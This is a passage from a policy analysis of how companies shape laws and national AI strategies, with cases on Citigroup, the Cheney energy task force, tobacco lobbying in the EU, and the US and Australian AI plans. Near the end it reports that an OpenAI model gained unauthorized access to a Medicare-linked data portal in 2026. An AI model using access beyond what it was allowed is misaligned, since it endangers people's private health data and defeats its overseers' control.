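It became law anyway. The House attached the text to a spending bill in 2014, and President Obama signed it that December as section 630 of a much larger act that funded the government (Howard, 2015). Swaps based on asset-backed securities, the kind that had collapsed in the crisis, mostly stayed under the original rule. In a letter to two members of Congress, Howard, Citigroup's deputy general counsel, calls the process "lengthy, transparent, robust and bipartisan" but doesn't mention who drafted the text.

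In 2013 a website called LobbyPlag, which the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems set up with German journalists and programmers, compared proposed amendments to the EU's data protection regulation with lobbying papers. Members of the European Parliament had proposed passages that closely followed papers from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce, among others. These matches don't prove that the lobbyists' wording reached the final law, because negotiators merged thousands of amendments into compromise texts before the EU adopted the regulation in 2016.

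In November 2021, Reuters reported that Amazon had drafted the bill that became Virginia's privacy law that year. State senator David Marsden introduced it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so consumers can't sue under it when a company misuses their data. The text largely followed a privacy bill that had failed in Washington State, so a computer comparison of bill texts would have pointed to Washington's legislators and missed Amazon.

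### Does a match prove influence?

Citigroup has a reasonable case that Congress wanted to change section 716 anyway. In February 2012, a House committee approved by voice vote an amendment that Howard describes as very close to the later law. Barney Frank, the congressman the Dodd-Frank Act is partly named after, said the section added no protection. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, doubted that it would make banks safer. Howard chose these statements to defend his employer, but they come from congressional hearings. The 2012 vote helps Citigroup's case less than it seems to, because it doesn't show who wrote the amendment.

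Money is another possible explanation. Seventy House Democrats voted for the swaps bill and 119 voted against it. Those who voted for it had received more from Citigroup and other financial institutions, according to MapLight's *Democrats Voting for Derivatives Bill Receive More Money From Citigroup* (2013). The contributions may have won votes, or the banks may have given to people who already agreed with them.

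Matching laws in several states can also have a common political cause. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2022) found that in the last two decades states under similar party control tended to adopt the same policies, even after accounting for voters' preferences. Two Republican legislatures might have passed similar laws without ALEC, though probably in different words.

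Still, "they wanted it anyway" is only a partial defense. Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists help legislators who already want a policy, and that this help can determine whether the policy advances. Legislators usually want far more laws than they have time to write. A company that pays to have some of them drafted affects which ones advance, and also settles details the sponsor may have had no opinion on. For instance, a lawmaker who wanted to relax section 716 may not have had a view on which swaps should stay under it.

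Learning who had drafted the swaps bill changed one member's vote. Daniel Kildee, a Michigan Democrat, supported the bill in committee, where it passed 53 to 6. Nobody had told him that Citigroup had drafted so much of it, and he voted against it on the House floor after newspapers reported this. He thought other members might have looked more closely if they had known. Lobbyists didn't have to disclose the drafts they gave to lawmakers. Nick Allard, a longtime lobbyist, argued that the source makes no difference, because members who propose a text are responsible for it and have to defend it. His argument holds only if members know what the text does, and several sponsors of copied bills plainly didn't.

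Public-interest groups write model bills too. The newspapers' list of copied bills includes taxes on sugary drinks, penalties for human trafficking and measures to help members of the military vote. Murt was the main sponsor of only one of his 72 bills, a workplace smoking ban from a liberal group. Allison Anderman of the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for gun control, said all laws are written this way. So copied text alone doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

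But Hertel-Fernandez found no group on the left that worked on ALEC's scale, and he attributes ALEC's advantage partly to the relationships it builds with new legislators at annual events. A civil society group could write an AI bill as good as industry's and still find no legislator to introduce it.

### Is copied law worse?

Copying model bills can introduce errors. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill in 2014 because it cited the wrong federal statute, a mistake legislators had carried over from an ALEC model. But copying can also save time, and states sometimes benefit from having the same rules as their neighbors. A specialist's draft may well be clearer than what an overworked legislator could produce alone.

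Joshua Jansa and Robert Dorrell tried to measure the overall effect of copying laws, as Route Fifty (2022) reported. They estimated how much of each state's text came from other states for laws against bullying and youth vaping and for a model law on organ donor registration. Then they compared results, using federal health surveys for the first two and registration figures for the third. Copying was associated with about a 12 percent reduction in success, though a copied law still did better than no law.

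Jansa suspects that negotiating a bill slowly brings in people who spot problems and later help make the law work, but the study doesn't establish this. States with few staff copy more, and they may also have fewer people to carry out a law, which could produce the same result. Nearly everyone also shares the goals of the three policies studied. A law that a company drafted about its own industry could also work exactly as the company intended and leave the public worse off.

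A model bill can also spread widely and change very little. "Right to Try" laws let terminally ill patients ask for experimental drugs. Cancer Treatment Centers of America, a for-profit hospital chain, wanted the policy. Its consultant came up with the name, and the company and the Goldwater Institute tested it on focus groups. The bill passed in 41 states, and Congress passed a version in 2018. But patients had been able to get such drugs since the 1970s, and about 1,000 a year were already doing so through a federal program that approved more than 90 percent of requests.

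## How does industry shape what a government considers in the first place?

By the time a lobbyist hands over a draft bill, the government has usually decided it wants a law. Officials have already settled what the problem is, which remedies to compare, how to measure success, who has to prove what, and how long people have to object. A company that influences those choices may not need to draft the bill itself.

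The US energy strategy of 2001 is probably the closest precedent for a national AI strategy. President George W. Bush set up a small group of officials, chaired by Vice President Dick Cheney, on January 29, 2001, and received its plan three and a half months later, on May 16. The companies the plan affected knew their business far better than most of the government did. Offshore's *Bush energy plan focuses on executive actions, local involvement* (2001) counted 105 recommendations, 73 of them directives to federal agencies, so much of the plan could go ahead without a vote in Congress. The fullest official account of how the group worked is *Energy Task Force* (2003), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office).

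### Naming the problem

Bush asked for one report on the difficulties private companies had in meeting energy needs, then a second recommending a policy. Cheney and the task force's executive director had agreed on that order in the administration's first week. California was in a power crisis, and nearly every meeting included an update on it.

A government that sees an energy crisis as a shortage of supply will look at drilling, refineries and faster permits. If it blamed the same crisis on a badly designed electricity market or wasteful use, it would look first at pricing rules or efficiency standards. Bush's instructions mentioned conservation and the environment, and officials drafted chapters on both, but the first report was about supply.

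Once a draft includes a diagnosis, officials who disagree with it have to argue for its removal. Thomas Gibson, a senior official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), complained in a memo to the task force that its draft "inappropriately implicates environmental programs as a major cause" of limits on refining capacity, as Grist reported when the memo became public in 2002. If environmental rules cause shortages, restraining those rules is an obvious remedy, and the oil industry had a proposal ready for doing so.

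### The first list of options

After briefing Bush on supply problems on March 19, the task force's staff asked each agency for an "option paper" including proposals for streamlining energy production. They also gave the agencies the Bush-Cheney campaign's energy initiatives to incorporate. Energy efficiency and fuel economy standards stayed on the list, but officials thought they were among five issues controversial enough to need a separate summary for Cheney and his colleagues.

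Industry also supplied options. Chevron, the National Mining Association and a refiners' association gave the energy secretary detailed recommendations. A senior Energy Department official asked for more recommendations from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, and the power company Southern Company, but also from a nonprofit that promotes energy efficiency.

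*Heavily Censored Energy Department Papers Show Industry is the Real Author* (2002), by NRDC, an environmental group that sued for the department's records, reports that a Southern Company lobbyist emailed the department in March 2001 to suggest "another issue" for the plan. The lobbyist wanted changes to the Clean Air Act and its enforcement, and the plan took up the suggestion. GAO's list of agendas fits this account, since the task force discussed New Source Review, a program that requires pollution controls on new and substantially modified plants, on April 18 and May 2. But power companies had complained about the program for years, so officials may have thought of it without the email.

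### Why a first draft persists

OpenAI's Australian blueprint makes 40 suggestions. If a team had time to examine ten of them and rejected half of those, 35 would still go forward, 30 of them unexamined. Options left out of the draft have no text for anyone to comment on. Agreement also makes a draft harder to change, because once five ministries have accepted a sentence, anyone who wants to change it has to persuade all five again.

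Psychologists have found another reason, called anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65, though the wheel had nothing to do with the question. This is good evidence about individuals guessing at a number they don't know, but weaker evidence about a ministry that has experts and several months to revise.

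Evidence from real policy texts is harder to get. *Quantifying the influence of the tobacco industry on EU governance* (Costa, Gilmore and colleagues, 2014) used word frequencies to place versions of a European Union tobacco law, starting with the consultation document, on a scale from 0 (the tobacco industry's position) to 1 (public health organizations' position). Such scores can show how far a text moved, but they can't prove that first drafts persist, because they don't show where the text would have ended up if officials had started from a different draft.

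Citigroup's swaps text stayed nearly intact, but many legislators wanted roughly what it contained. Officials changed the energy strategy more, cutting its chapters from ten to eight and rewriting them to fit the recommendations. So the effect is plausible, and probably strongest for details that nobody has time to check, but its size in government is unknown.

### Setting the timetable

A short deadline favors whoever already has a written proposal. The officials from different agencies who reviewed drafts of the energy strategy last met on April 3. For the rest of the month, the task force's staff worked mostly alone, choosing recommendations and rewriting chapters around them. They sent the chapters back to the agencies without the recommendations. On April 30, they invited each agency's head or chief of staff to read the recommendations at the White House. They described the draft chapters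 as final and accepted only high-priority comments.

The American Petroleum Institute (API) had emailed the Energy Department a suggested executive order on March 20, the day after Bush's briefing on supply problems, just as officials turned to remedies. API had already shared position papers during the election campaign, and its president, Red Cavaney, later went over them with the task force's staff, according to CNNMoney (2010). Any industry influence may therefore have begun before the task force existed, and records of the task force's meetings would not show it.

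### From an email to an executive order

Grist reported that API's draft would have made agencies examine whether environmental rules caused "inordinate complications in energy production and supply". The strategy recommended an order on the same subject, and Bush signed one on May 18, two days after receiving the strategy. *Executive Order 13211* (2001) makes agencies write a "Statement of Energy Effects" for major rules likely to do significant harm to energy supply, distribution or use. NRDC calls the order nearly identical to API's draft in structure and impact, and "nearly verbatim in a key section".

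However, some of the government's wording is much older. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, and the strategy's own *Summary of Recommendations*, by the National Energy Policy Development Group, follows that law closely.

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| National Environmental Policy Act, 1969 | "any adverse environmental effects which cannot be avoided should the proposal be implemented" |
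| API's suggested order, March 20, 2001 | "inordinate complications in energy production and supply" |
| The strategy's recommendation, May 2001 | "any adverse energy effects that cannot be avoided should the proposal be implemented" |
| Executive Order 13211, May 18, 2001 | "any adverse effects on energy supply, distribution, or use", again "should the proposal be implemented" |

API proposed this particular remedy in writing two months before the government adopted it. API's draft and the order may match partly because both drew on the 1969 wording, which any energy lawyer would have known, but NRDC's point still stands because the idea matters more than the phrasing.

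The order also shows how a government can choose a measure of success without saying so. Agencies must write a statement that reports any shortfalls in supply, price increases and greater use of foreign energy, and they must look for alternatives. An earlier order already required them to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, so the new statement added a second review of energy costs but not of clean air.

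*Impact of Executive Order 13211 on environmental regulation* (Geltman, Gill and Jovanovic, 2016) found that the order had almost no effect on environmental and conservation rules. Agencies usually concluded in a few stock sentences that a rule wasn't a "significant energy action". The order largely left that judgment to them, and companies had no right to enforce it in court. Bush had described the statement as a "yellow light" that asked agencies to pause but wouldn't stop them from acting.

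### What nobody could establish

GAO found that the outsiders who advised Cheney's energy task force and its agencies came mainly from the petroleum, coal, nuclear, natural gas and electricity industries. Academics, environmental groups and private citizens played a smaller part. Cheney met the chairman of the energy company Enron, and the staff met Enron's representatives twice. In *Data Shows Industry had Extensive Access to Cheney's Energy Task Force* (2002), NRDC counted 25 industry contacts for every non-industry contact. The Washington Post's *Energy Task Force Meetings Participants*, which draws on a document from a former White House official, lists about 300 groups and individuals, including the American Petroleum Institute and the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife.

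GAO could not establish how officials chose whom to meet, which submissions they asked for, or whether any submission influenced the strategy. Officials who attended the task force's formal meetings could not remember whether anyone took minutes.

On April 19, 2001, while the task force was still working, two Democratic congressmen, John Dingell and Henry Waxman, had asked GAO to investigate it. Cheney's office replied that GAO had no authority to do so. GAO dropped its request for minutes but still received only 77 pages, including a pizza receipt and four pages of illegible scribbling. In February 2002 GAO sued Cheney, which it called unprecedented in a press statement. A judge dismissed the case that December on jurisdictional grounds, without deciding whether GAO had a right to the records, and GAO didn't appeal.

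NRDC had more success under the Freedom of Information Act, when a court ordered the Energy Department to release records. NRDC's *Cheney Energy Task Force* puts the total at roughly 13,500 pages. Agencies had blacked out material on more than a third of the pages that GAO reviewed from this and related lawsuits. The campaign group Judicial Watch also sued, arguing that industry representatives had effectively been members of the task force, which would have made it subject to a law requiring advisory committees to be open. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2005 because the outsiders had no vote or veto.

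The Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry expertise crucial to energy policy-making* (2003) argued that meetings with industry should have been the least controversial part of the report by GAO, Congress's auditor. The meetings were reasonable, since a government planning for refineries has to talk to the people who run them. But GAO spent more than two years investigating and still couldn't say what the meetings had changed.

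### Moving the burden of proof

In the 1990s, British American Tobacco (BAT) tried to change how the European Union decides whether to regulate any hazardous product. For *Working the System*, Smith, Fooks and colleagues (2010) reviewed nearly 6,800 internal documents that lawsuits in the United States had forced tobacco companies to release. Of these, 714 concerned BAT's attempts to influence European regulatory reform. The researchers also interviewed 16 people, half of them current or former European Commission staff.

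British American Tobacco (BAT) feared bans on tobacco advertising and on smoking in public places. It wanted the EU to require a formal risk assessment, within a cost-benefit analysis, before passing any law. According to one internal document, a government that wanted to ban smoking in public would then have to make a convincing case that second-hand smoke harmed non-smokers and that a ban would significantly improve health. The companies also wanted to limit officials' use of the precautionary principle, which calls for action against severe or irreversible harm even before scientists agree on how likely it is.

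Suppose officials think there is a 40 percent chance that a product will cause €10 billion of harm, which a rule costing €1 billion would prevent. On average the rule would prevent €4 billion of harm, so it is worth having. But the government can't pass it if it must first show that the harm is more likely than not. Officials will often be this uncertain about the worst risks from AI, so a strategy's rules about who must prove what may matter more than its list of policies.

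The way officials count costs and benefits can also favor industry. A company can put a figure on the cost of new equipment, but the health benefits may be spread over millions of people and several decades. BAT had received advice that benefits were often harder to quantify than costs.

A consultancy told British American Tobacco (BAT) to work through a "front" organization and recruit other well-known companies. BAT approached the European Policy Centre, a respected Brussels think tank, which set up a Risk Assessment Forum on behalf of BAT and its allies. Companies including Shell, Bayer, Coca-Cola and Tesco joined the forum or took part in its events. The allies then lobbied governments that were renegotiating the EU's treaty, concentrating on Germany, Britain, Ireland and the Netherlands.

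The Treaty of Amsterdam, signed in October 1997, came with a protocol requiring the European Commission to consult widely before proposing laws and to keep burdens on businesses, governments and citizens to a minimum and in proportion to each law's aim. A British American Tobacco (BAT) document called this an "important victory". BAT then paid for a 1998 conference on risk that the British government officially sponsored, and helped fund a campaign for compulsory business impact assessments. From 2002 the Commission developed a broader assessment system meant to cover economic, social and environmental effects. A review of the 137 assessments it carried out in 2005 and 2006 found that more than half didn't contain the word "health".

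Smith and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that BAT and other large companies "fundamentally altered EU policymaking". The Commission had used a weak form of business impact assessment since 1986, and Europe's main employers' federation already supported cost-benefit analysis in 1995. The protocol mentions neither cost-benefit analysis nor risk assessment, and whoever wrote BAT's account of its victory had a reason to take credit. The documents are much better evidence of what BAT intended and how well it hid its role. None of the Commission staff interviewed knew that the tobacco industry had campaigned for impact assessment.

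### Why a procedure outlasts a decision

A company that defeats one smoking ban still has to fight the next, whereas a rule about how to make laws applies to every later proposal, including those about products not yet invented. Such a rule is hard to reverse because officials write guidelines and train staff around it, and changing one in an EU treaty takes the agreement of every member state. Companies can also defend the rule without defending tobacco, because asking a government to count the costs sounds reasonable and often is. For example, a good impact assessment would have revealed the missing scenarios behind OpenAI's A$115 billion figure.

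By 2010, chemical companies had gained more from the EU's system than tobacco companies had. In 2003 the Commission consulted on REACH, a law meant to make companies, rather than regulators, supply the data to support claims that their chemicals were safe. One part of the Commission hired the consultancy Arthur D. Little to assess the costs. The firm was already doing the same job for the German chemical industry, and it used the same methods for both. Its estimate was 300 to 600 times the Commission's most conservative one. Three industry-sponsored studies later became part of the official assessment, and two of the campaign groups invited to monitor them withdrew in protest. The industry weakened key parts of the proposal, including a requirement to replace some of the most hazardous chemicals, but it didn't stop the law.

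API also won a change in procedure, Executive Order 13211, but it achieved very little. The European change may have had more effect because companies there had somewhere to take a complaint. In 2008, for example, a tobacco company complained to the Commission's Impact Assessment Board that an assessment of smoke-free rules broke the Commission's own guidelines. A government that adopts a procedure at a developer's suggestion should therefore check who can use it to challenge a policy and what happens to the policy while the challenge is considered.

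### When industry sets the agenda and loses

Smith and colleagues found that, up to 2010, the tobacco industry's use of impact assessment had apparently delayed EU tobacco laws but not stopped or significantly weakened them. *The revision of the 2014 European tobacco products directive* (Peeters, Costa and colleagues, 2015) reports that the industry expected further changes in EU procedure to help it with the next law. The EU still adopted that law, which requires health warnings covering 65 percent of the front and back of cigarette packs.

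The energy strategy had mixed results in Congress. On April 3, 2001, the task force discussed both the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, where oil companies wanted to drill, and hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting oil and gas. Drilling in the refuge became one of the country's best-known environmental disputes, and Congress left it out of the energy law it passed in 2005. The same law exempted hydraulic fracturing, which few voters had heard of then, from some federal environmental rules. It also repealed a 1935 law on utility holding companies, a change that Waxman's staff had discussed in *How the White House Energy Plan Benefitted Enron* (2002), though Enron had gone bankrupt before the repeal.

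Political scientists have found a similar pattern elsewhere. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Voters rarely paid attention to the subject, and organized managers generally got the rules they wanted because they had expertise and legislators deferred to them. Culpepper argues that these advantages shrink once the public starts to care. Mark A. Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) finds that when American businesses were united on an issue, they tended to lose unless the public agreed with them. The issues that unite business, such as taxes and pollution, also get the most press coverage.

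These findings show a limit to what a developer can achieve by setting an agenda, but they cover only visible disputes. If a company keeps an option off the list, researchers have no vote to count as a win for the company. Public attention is also uneven within a subject. Voters may follow an argument about whether to regulate AI but never hear about the definition of a "significant" model update, even though that definition could determine how often models must be tested.

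## How far have developers shaped national AI strategies?

National AI strategies contain much of what AI developers ask for. They would probably contain a lot of it anyway, because almost every government wants skilled workers, reliable electricity and more productive businesses. Matches between a roadmap and a strategy are therefore weak evidence of developers' influence unless they involve policies that governments would have been unlikely to adopt otherwise.

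### A way to look for influence

A researcher can list a developer's requests, mark the ones that few others made, and check which of those appear in the final strategy. For each match, drafts and meeting records may show when the idea entered the text. Earlier speeches and policies may show whether the government already wanted it.

Suppose a developer makes 20 requests and the government adopts 12 of them, or 60 percent. Many others had also made 14 of the requests, and the government adopted 11 of those. It adopted only one of the six that few others had made. If a minister had promised that policy a year earlier, none of the 12 adoptions suggests that the developer changed the strategy. Even if no minister had, the researcher should check how often the government adopted unusual requests from universities or trade unions. If it adopted one in six of those as well, the developer had no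 special advantage.

This method sets aside common requests, so it misses what the industry achieved together when every developer and trade association asks for the same thing. It helps to look separately at requests on which companies agreed and other groups didn't. Neither comparison can detect an option that nobody proposed and officials never considered.

### The US AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan is a good test case because the government had already released all 10,068 comments it received. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI to sort the comments and described the results in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). About 93 percent came from individuals, and most of those were very short and negative. IFP extracted 4,784 policy recommendations from the submissions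 of 721 organizations. It tagged 1,129 of them as about infrastructure and 194 as about export controls. Compared with other organizations, frontier developers concentrated on global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 submissions closely and used a Google model to classify the full set. They finished in June, a month before the plan came out, so the plan can't have affected which requests they picked out. They found that companies agreed the United States should lead in AI but disagreed about how. The table compares requests on six issues with the plan.

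| Issue | What frontier developers wanted | What the government put in the plan | Who else had a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | OpenAI and Google: a federal override | Less federal AI money for states with burdensome rules, but no override | Venture capital firms and business associations, in favor of an override |
| Chip exports | Anthropic: tighter controls. OpenAI and Microsoft: easier access for more countries | Stricter enforcement, location checks for chips, and a program to sell US AI to allies | Think tanks, mostly on controls |
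| Model weights | Anthropic: export restrictions on some weights | Support for open models | Meta and IBM, in favor of open models |
| Copyright | OpenAI and Google: continued freedom to train on copyrighted work | Nothing | Thousands of individuals, many worried about artists |
| Evaluation | Anthropic: compulsory tests if evidence pointed to critical security risks. OpenAI: a voluntary arrangement | Federal testing in partnership with developers, with no duty to take part | Many organizations, in favor of standard tests or a federal testing body |
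| Electricity | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic: faster permits for transmission lines | Faster permits and a stronger grid | Many organizations, in favor of faster permits |

The match on electricity is among the closest in the table, but it is some of the weakest evidence of developers' influence because President Trump had already declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, nearly eight weeks before comments closed.

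Anthropic made some of the most unusual requests, and the government turned down most of them. It did not make testing compulsory or limit exports of model weights. The plan also left out the national target Anthropic had requested, of 50 extra gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. A week before the plan came out, Nvidia said the administration would let it resume selling H20 chips to China, sales that Anthropic wanted banned.

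Anthropic had more success with its request that the government keep the AI Safety Institute, which looked vulnerable because the Biden administration had created it. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the plan gave it the job of testing frontier models for national security risks. Anthropic may have helped to save it. But IFP found that other organizations also asked for a well-funded federal testing body, so the outcome doesn't show whether Anthropic's request made a difference.

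Think tanks are more likely than any developer to have influenced the plan's passages on enforcing chip controls. They concentrated on this subject more than other organizations. The recommendations that IFP collected included two ideas that appear in the plan, location features for chips and intelligence sharing with the agency that enforces the controls. IFP is a think tank with its own interest in the subject, but anyone can check its claims in the database.

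On copyright, the government followed neither the companies nor the public. About 95 percent of the individual comments, nearly 9,000, concerned AI and copyright, but the White House plan has no passage on the subject. OpenAI and Google didn't get the passage they wanted either, though Trump said at the launch that AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from.

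State AI laws are the best test of the companies' joint influence, because the companies largely agreed that federal policy should override those laws, while civil society groups tended to welcome state experiments. The White House's plan came closer to the companies' view but gave them less than they wanted. Three weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, so the White House had little prospect of a quick override. Trump went further in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Industry lobbying may have contributed to both the plan and the December order. But Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to US leadership in AI in January 2025, before any company sent a comment, and his own views would explain much of the result.

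The program to sell American AI abroad is the part of the plan that developers are most likely to have influenced. Frontier developers focused on global engagement more than other organizations did, and under the plan, the Commerce Department was to collect proposals from groups of companies for export packages of chips, models and applications. But the government had moved early here too. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that American AI should remain the world's gold standard. Companies could still have shaped the details, such as the decision to ask industry groups for the packages. Drafts of the plan would help to settle this, but the White House hasn't published them.

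The government also included at least one policy that companies had little reason to want. It told agencies to buy language models only from developers that keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", which gives officials a way to penalize a company for its model's answers. The rule isn't among the requests Carvão and colleagues describe.

### OpenAI and Australia's National AI Plan

Australia's government consulted selected groups and has no public database like the American one, so it's hard to tell which requests were unusual. But emails and briefing notes obtained under the country's freedom of information law show some of the contacts that the American comments leave out.

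OpenAI met often with the Australian government in 2025. On May 13, when the company was still proposing its economic blueprint, it and its consultants met staff of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which wrote the national AI plan. OpenAI's chief economist met the industry minister, Tim Ayres, on June 30, the day before the blueprint's launch. Capital Brief described the company's visit that week as part of "what looks like a quite forthright lobbying campaign".

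Officials gave Ayres an advance copy of the blueprint and a page of talking points for the June 30 meeting. They told him the government was considering infrastructure, the local AI industry and adoption as areas for its own plan. They wrote that these areas "appear to be aligned" with the opportunities OpenAI had identified, and suggested he ask what else the plan could cover.

This is the most suggestive passage in the released files. Officials may have moved toward OpenAI after the May meeting, or OpenAI may have written a blueprint to fit what the government already wanted, as a sensible lobbyist would. The government had announced its plan in December 2024, with investment, skills and AI capability among its aims, which favors the second reading but doesn't rule out some influence on the details.

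The government was preparing an unannounced plan to use more AI in the public service, and officials noted in the same brief that OpenAI's proposals on the subject might be a good way to gauge public reaction. Ayres's talking points also included the option of asking for OpenAI's views on the plan. In September the Department of Finance expected that OpenAI might want to discuss it with the minister in charge. OpenAI therefore had a chance to comment early on a plan to expand a market in which it sells. The released pages don't show whether this changed anything.

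Treasury (2025) briefed the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, for a meeting with OpenAI on September 18. It noted that many of the blueprint's themes "may be addressed" through actions the government had announced after an economic roundtable in August. OpenAI had told Treasury in June that planning and approvals for data centers needed to improve. Investors at a separate roundtable had made the same complaint, so OpenAI's request was not unusual.

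Some of OpenAI's more specific requests failed. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), published on December 2, contains no new tax incentive for businesses that adopt AI. OpenAI had also asked for copyright law that would speed up AI development, but the plan confirms that the government had ruled out an exception allowing companies to mine copyrighted text and data. The plan comes closest to meeting a specific request on public data. The government said it would explore making its statistics bureau's economic datasets available in ways that support AI training, which would help OpenAI and every Australian company training a model.

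### The announcement three days later

Some of the most detailed emails concern a different event, OpenAI's December 5 announcement of a data center agreement with the Australian company NEXTDC and AI training for 1.2 million workers and small businesses. In the days before, OpenAI sent ministers' offices a run sheet, a confidential summary and draft press releases, and invited suggestions. In one email, it said it had removed the space for a government quote.

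The government also sent OpenAI the National AI Plan at 5:40 p.m. on December 1, under embargo until 10 the next morning. Files from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that Anthropic received a copy the same day. That was much too late for either company to change the text. The emails show that OpenAI had good access to the government and that both wanted favorable publicity, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI wrote any of the plan.

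One meeting is harder to dismiss. The chief of staff to Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, arranged to speak to OpenAI on November 17, while officials and ministers' offices were still editing the plan. They may have discussed the coming announcement, the plan or both, but the subject isn't in the released emails, and the department withheld dozens of pages as confidential or commercially valuable.

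The clearest example of a developer changing an Australian government document is a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, signed about four months after the plan came out. In February 2026, officials told Anthropic that they had accepted its changes "with only two minor exceptions". The memorandum isn't binding, and each side would expect to edit a document that both had to sign, but officials described it as a way to advance the plan's goals. Strategies leave many details for later, and a company can have more say over those details than it had over the strategy.

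### Whose numbers did Australia use?

The plan doesn't include OpenAI's headline figure of A$115 billion a year by 2030. Treasury's brief for the September meeting cites a similar figure, A$116 billion, but it comes from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, and covers ten years. That averages about A$12 billion a year, roughly a tenth of OpenAI's figure. Treasury also warned that some estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth were 30 times higher than others.

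The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had earlier given a much larger figure on its website, saying that AI and automation could add up to A$600 billion a year to GDP by 2030. The government's final plan included no GDP estimate. Officials who had seen figures from A$12 billion to A$600 billion a year may have decided that none was safe to publish.

The government did use some industry evidence. It cited Anthropic twice for the finding that Australia ranks third in the world in use of Claude, adjusted for population. It also repeated a Tech Council of Australia claim that AI could help raise the share of lung cancers detected at the earliest stage from 16 to 64 percent. The Claude statistic is harmless, but the cancer claim is about medical benefits and comes from an association whose members sell technology, and the government mentioned no other source for it.

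OpenAI also paid for economic research that reached officials under other organisations' names. In October 2025 it invited Ayres to launch *Australia's AI Opportunity*, a report on three economic scenarios, and disclosed in the invitation that it had funded the work. Several industry associations were to release the report together. The plan's reference list doesn't include it, but a minister who heard the same argument from a developer and several associations could easily have counted it more than once.

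### A rival claim about the unions

On the day the plan came out, the opposition's O'Brien, Hawke and Kennedy (2025) said in *Tim Ayres' Early Christmas Present for the Unions* that it had been "written by unions, for unions". The claim is useful because it can be tested against drafts of the plan.

Department of Industry, Science and Resources emails from November 2025 include two versions of a paragraph on AI at work. In the earlier version, the government promised to maintain workplace relations settings and consult workers. In the later one, it promised to ensure that those settings were fair and that consultation was "meaningful". The published plan uses the later, stronger wording. A ministerial aide had also asked for a longer section on how AI affects workers.

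So the text did shift toward what unions wanted, but the emails don't show that a union asked for the changes. A Labor minister's office might well have made them unprompted. This is still better evidence than anyone has produced for OpenAI, but the comparison isn't fair because the department removed everything outside the scope of the information request, leaving only text about workers and unions. A request for drafts of the data center chapter might have turned up evidence of OpenAI's influence.

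### Why Australia shelved its guardrails

The plan's most important choice for safety was to leave out the ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI that Ed Husic, then the industry minister, had proposed in September 2024. These included testing, human oversight and record keeping. The government instead relied on existing laws, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise regulators. Region (2025) reported that Ayres said the guardrails were on hold for now.

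The dates make it hard to credit OpenAI's blueprint, released on July 1, 2025, with this change. Riley reported in *Husic's AI regulatory plans upended by freewheeling Trump* that the government had paused the guardrails because the Trump administration was heading in the opposite direction. Husic was still minister at the time, and he lost the job in May. In August, the Productivity Commission recommended holding off on guardrails until the government had checked existing law for gaps. Chalmers said after that month's roundtable that a review of gaps would come before any separate AI act, according to InnovationAus' *News Wrap*.

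Husic himself blames Washington. "We blinked in the face of Donald Trump," he told the television program Four Corners (ABC News, 2026). He mentioned Trump's and Elon Musk's earlier hostility to Australia's social media laws. Ayres replied that the decision had nothing to do with the Trump administration and pointed to the government's ban on social media for children under 16. Both men have an interest in their version, since Husic is defending a policy he lost and no minister would want to admit giving in to foreign pressure.

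Companies could have had influence under either account. American developers may have complained to Washington about foreign rules, and Australian trade associations had lobbied at home. Treasury began the sensitivities section of its September brief by noting that investors and business want regulatory clarity on AI, but it withheld the lines that follow.

A government may also avoid rules that companies dislike without being asked. When Anthropic's chief executive visited Canberra in April 2026, officials put encouraging the company to invest at the top of their list of aims. One of the plan's nine actions is to attract investment. Ministers who badly want data centers have a reason to hesitate over regulation, and that motive wouldn't appear in developers' emails. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested with the available documents.

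The policy lasted less than a year. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. On November 10 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a regulator and mandatory safeguards for frontier developers (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards*, 2026). Developers will have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls during development and deployment, and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the breach.

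The breach explains Australia's measures much better than OpenAI's request to the US Congress for compulsory evaluation a few months earlier, though someone looking for a match could find one here too. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the measures as the government's response to the breach. In June, Ayres had told Four Corners that he was not yet persuaded that an AI act written in 2026 would be adequate even for 2027.

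### Canada's task force

Canada gave industry a more formal role in preparing its strategy, which was published in June 2026. In October 2025 the government held a 30-day public consultation and appointed a task force of people from companies, universities and civil society. One member was Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of Cohere, a Toronto company that trains language models.

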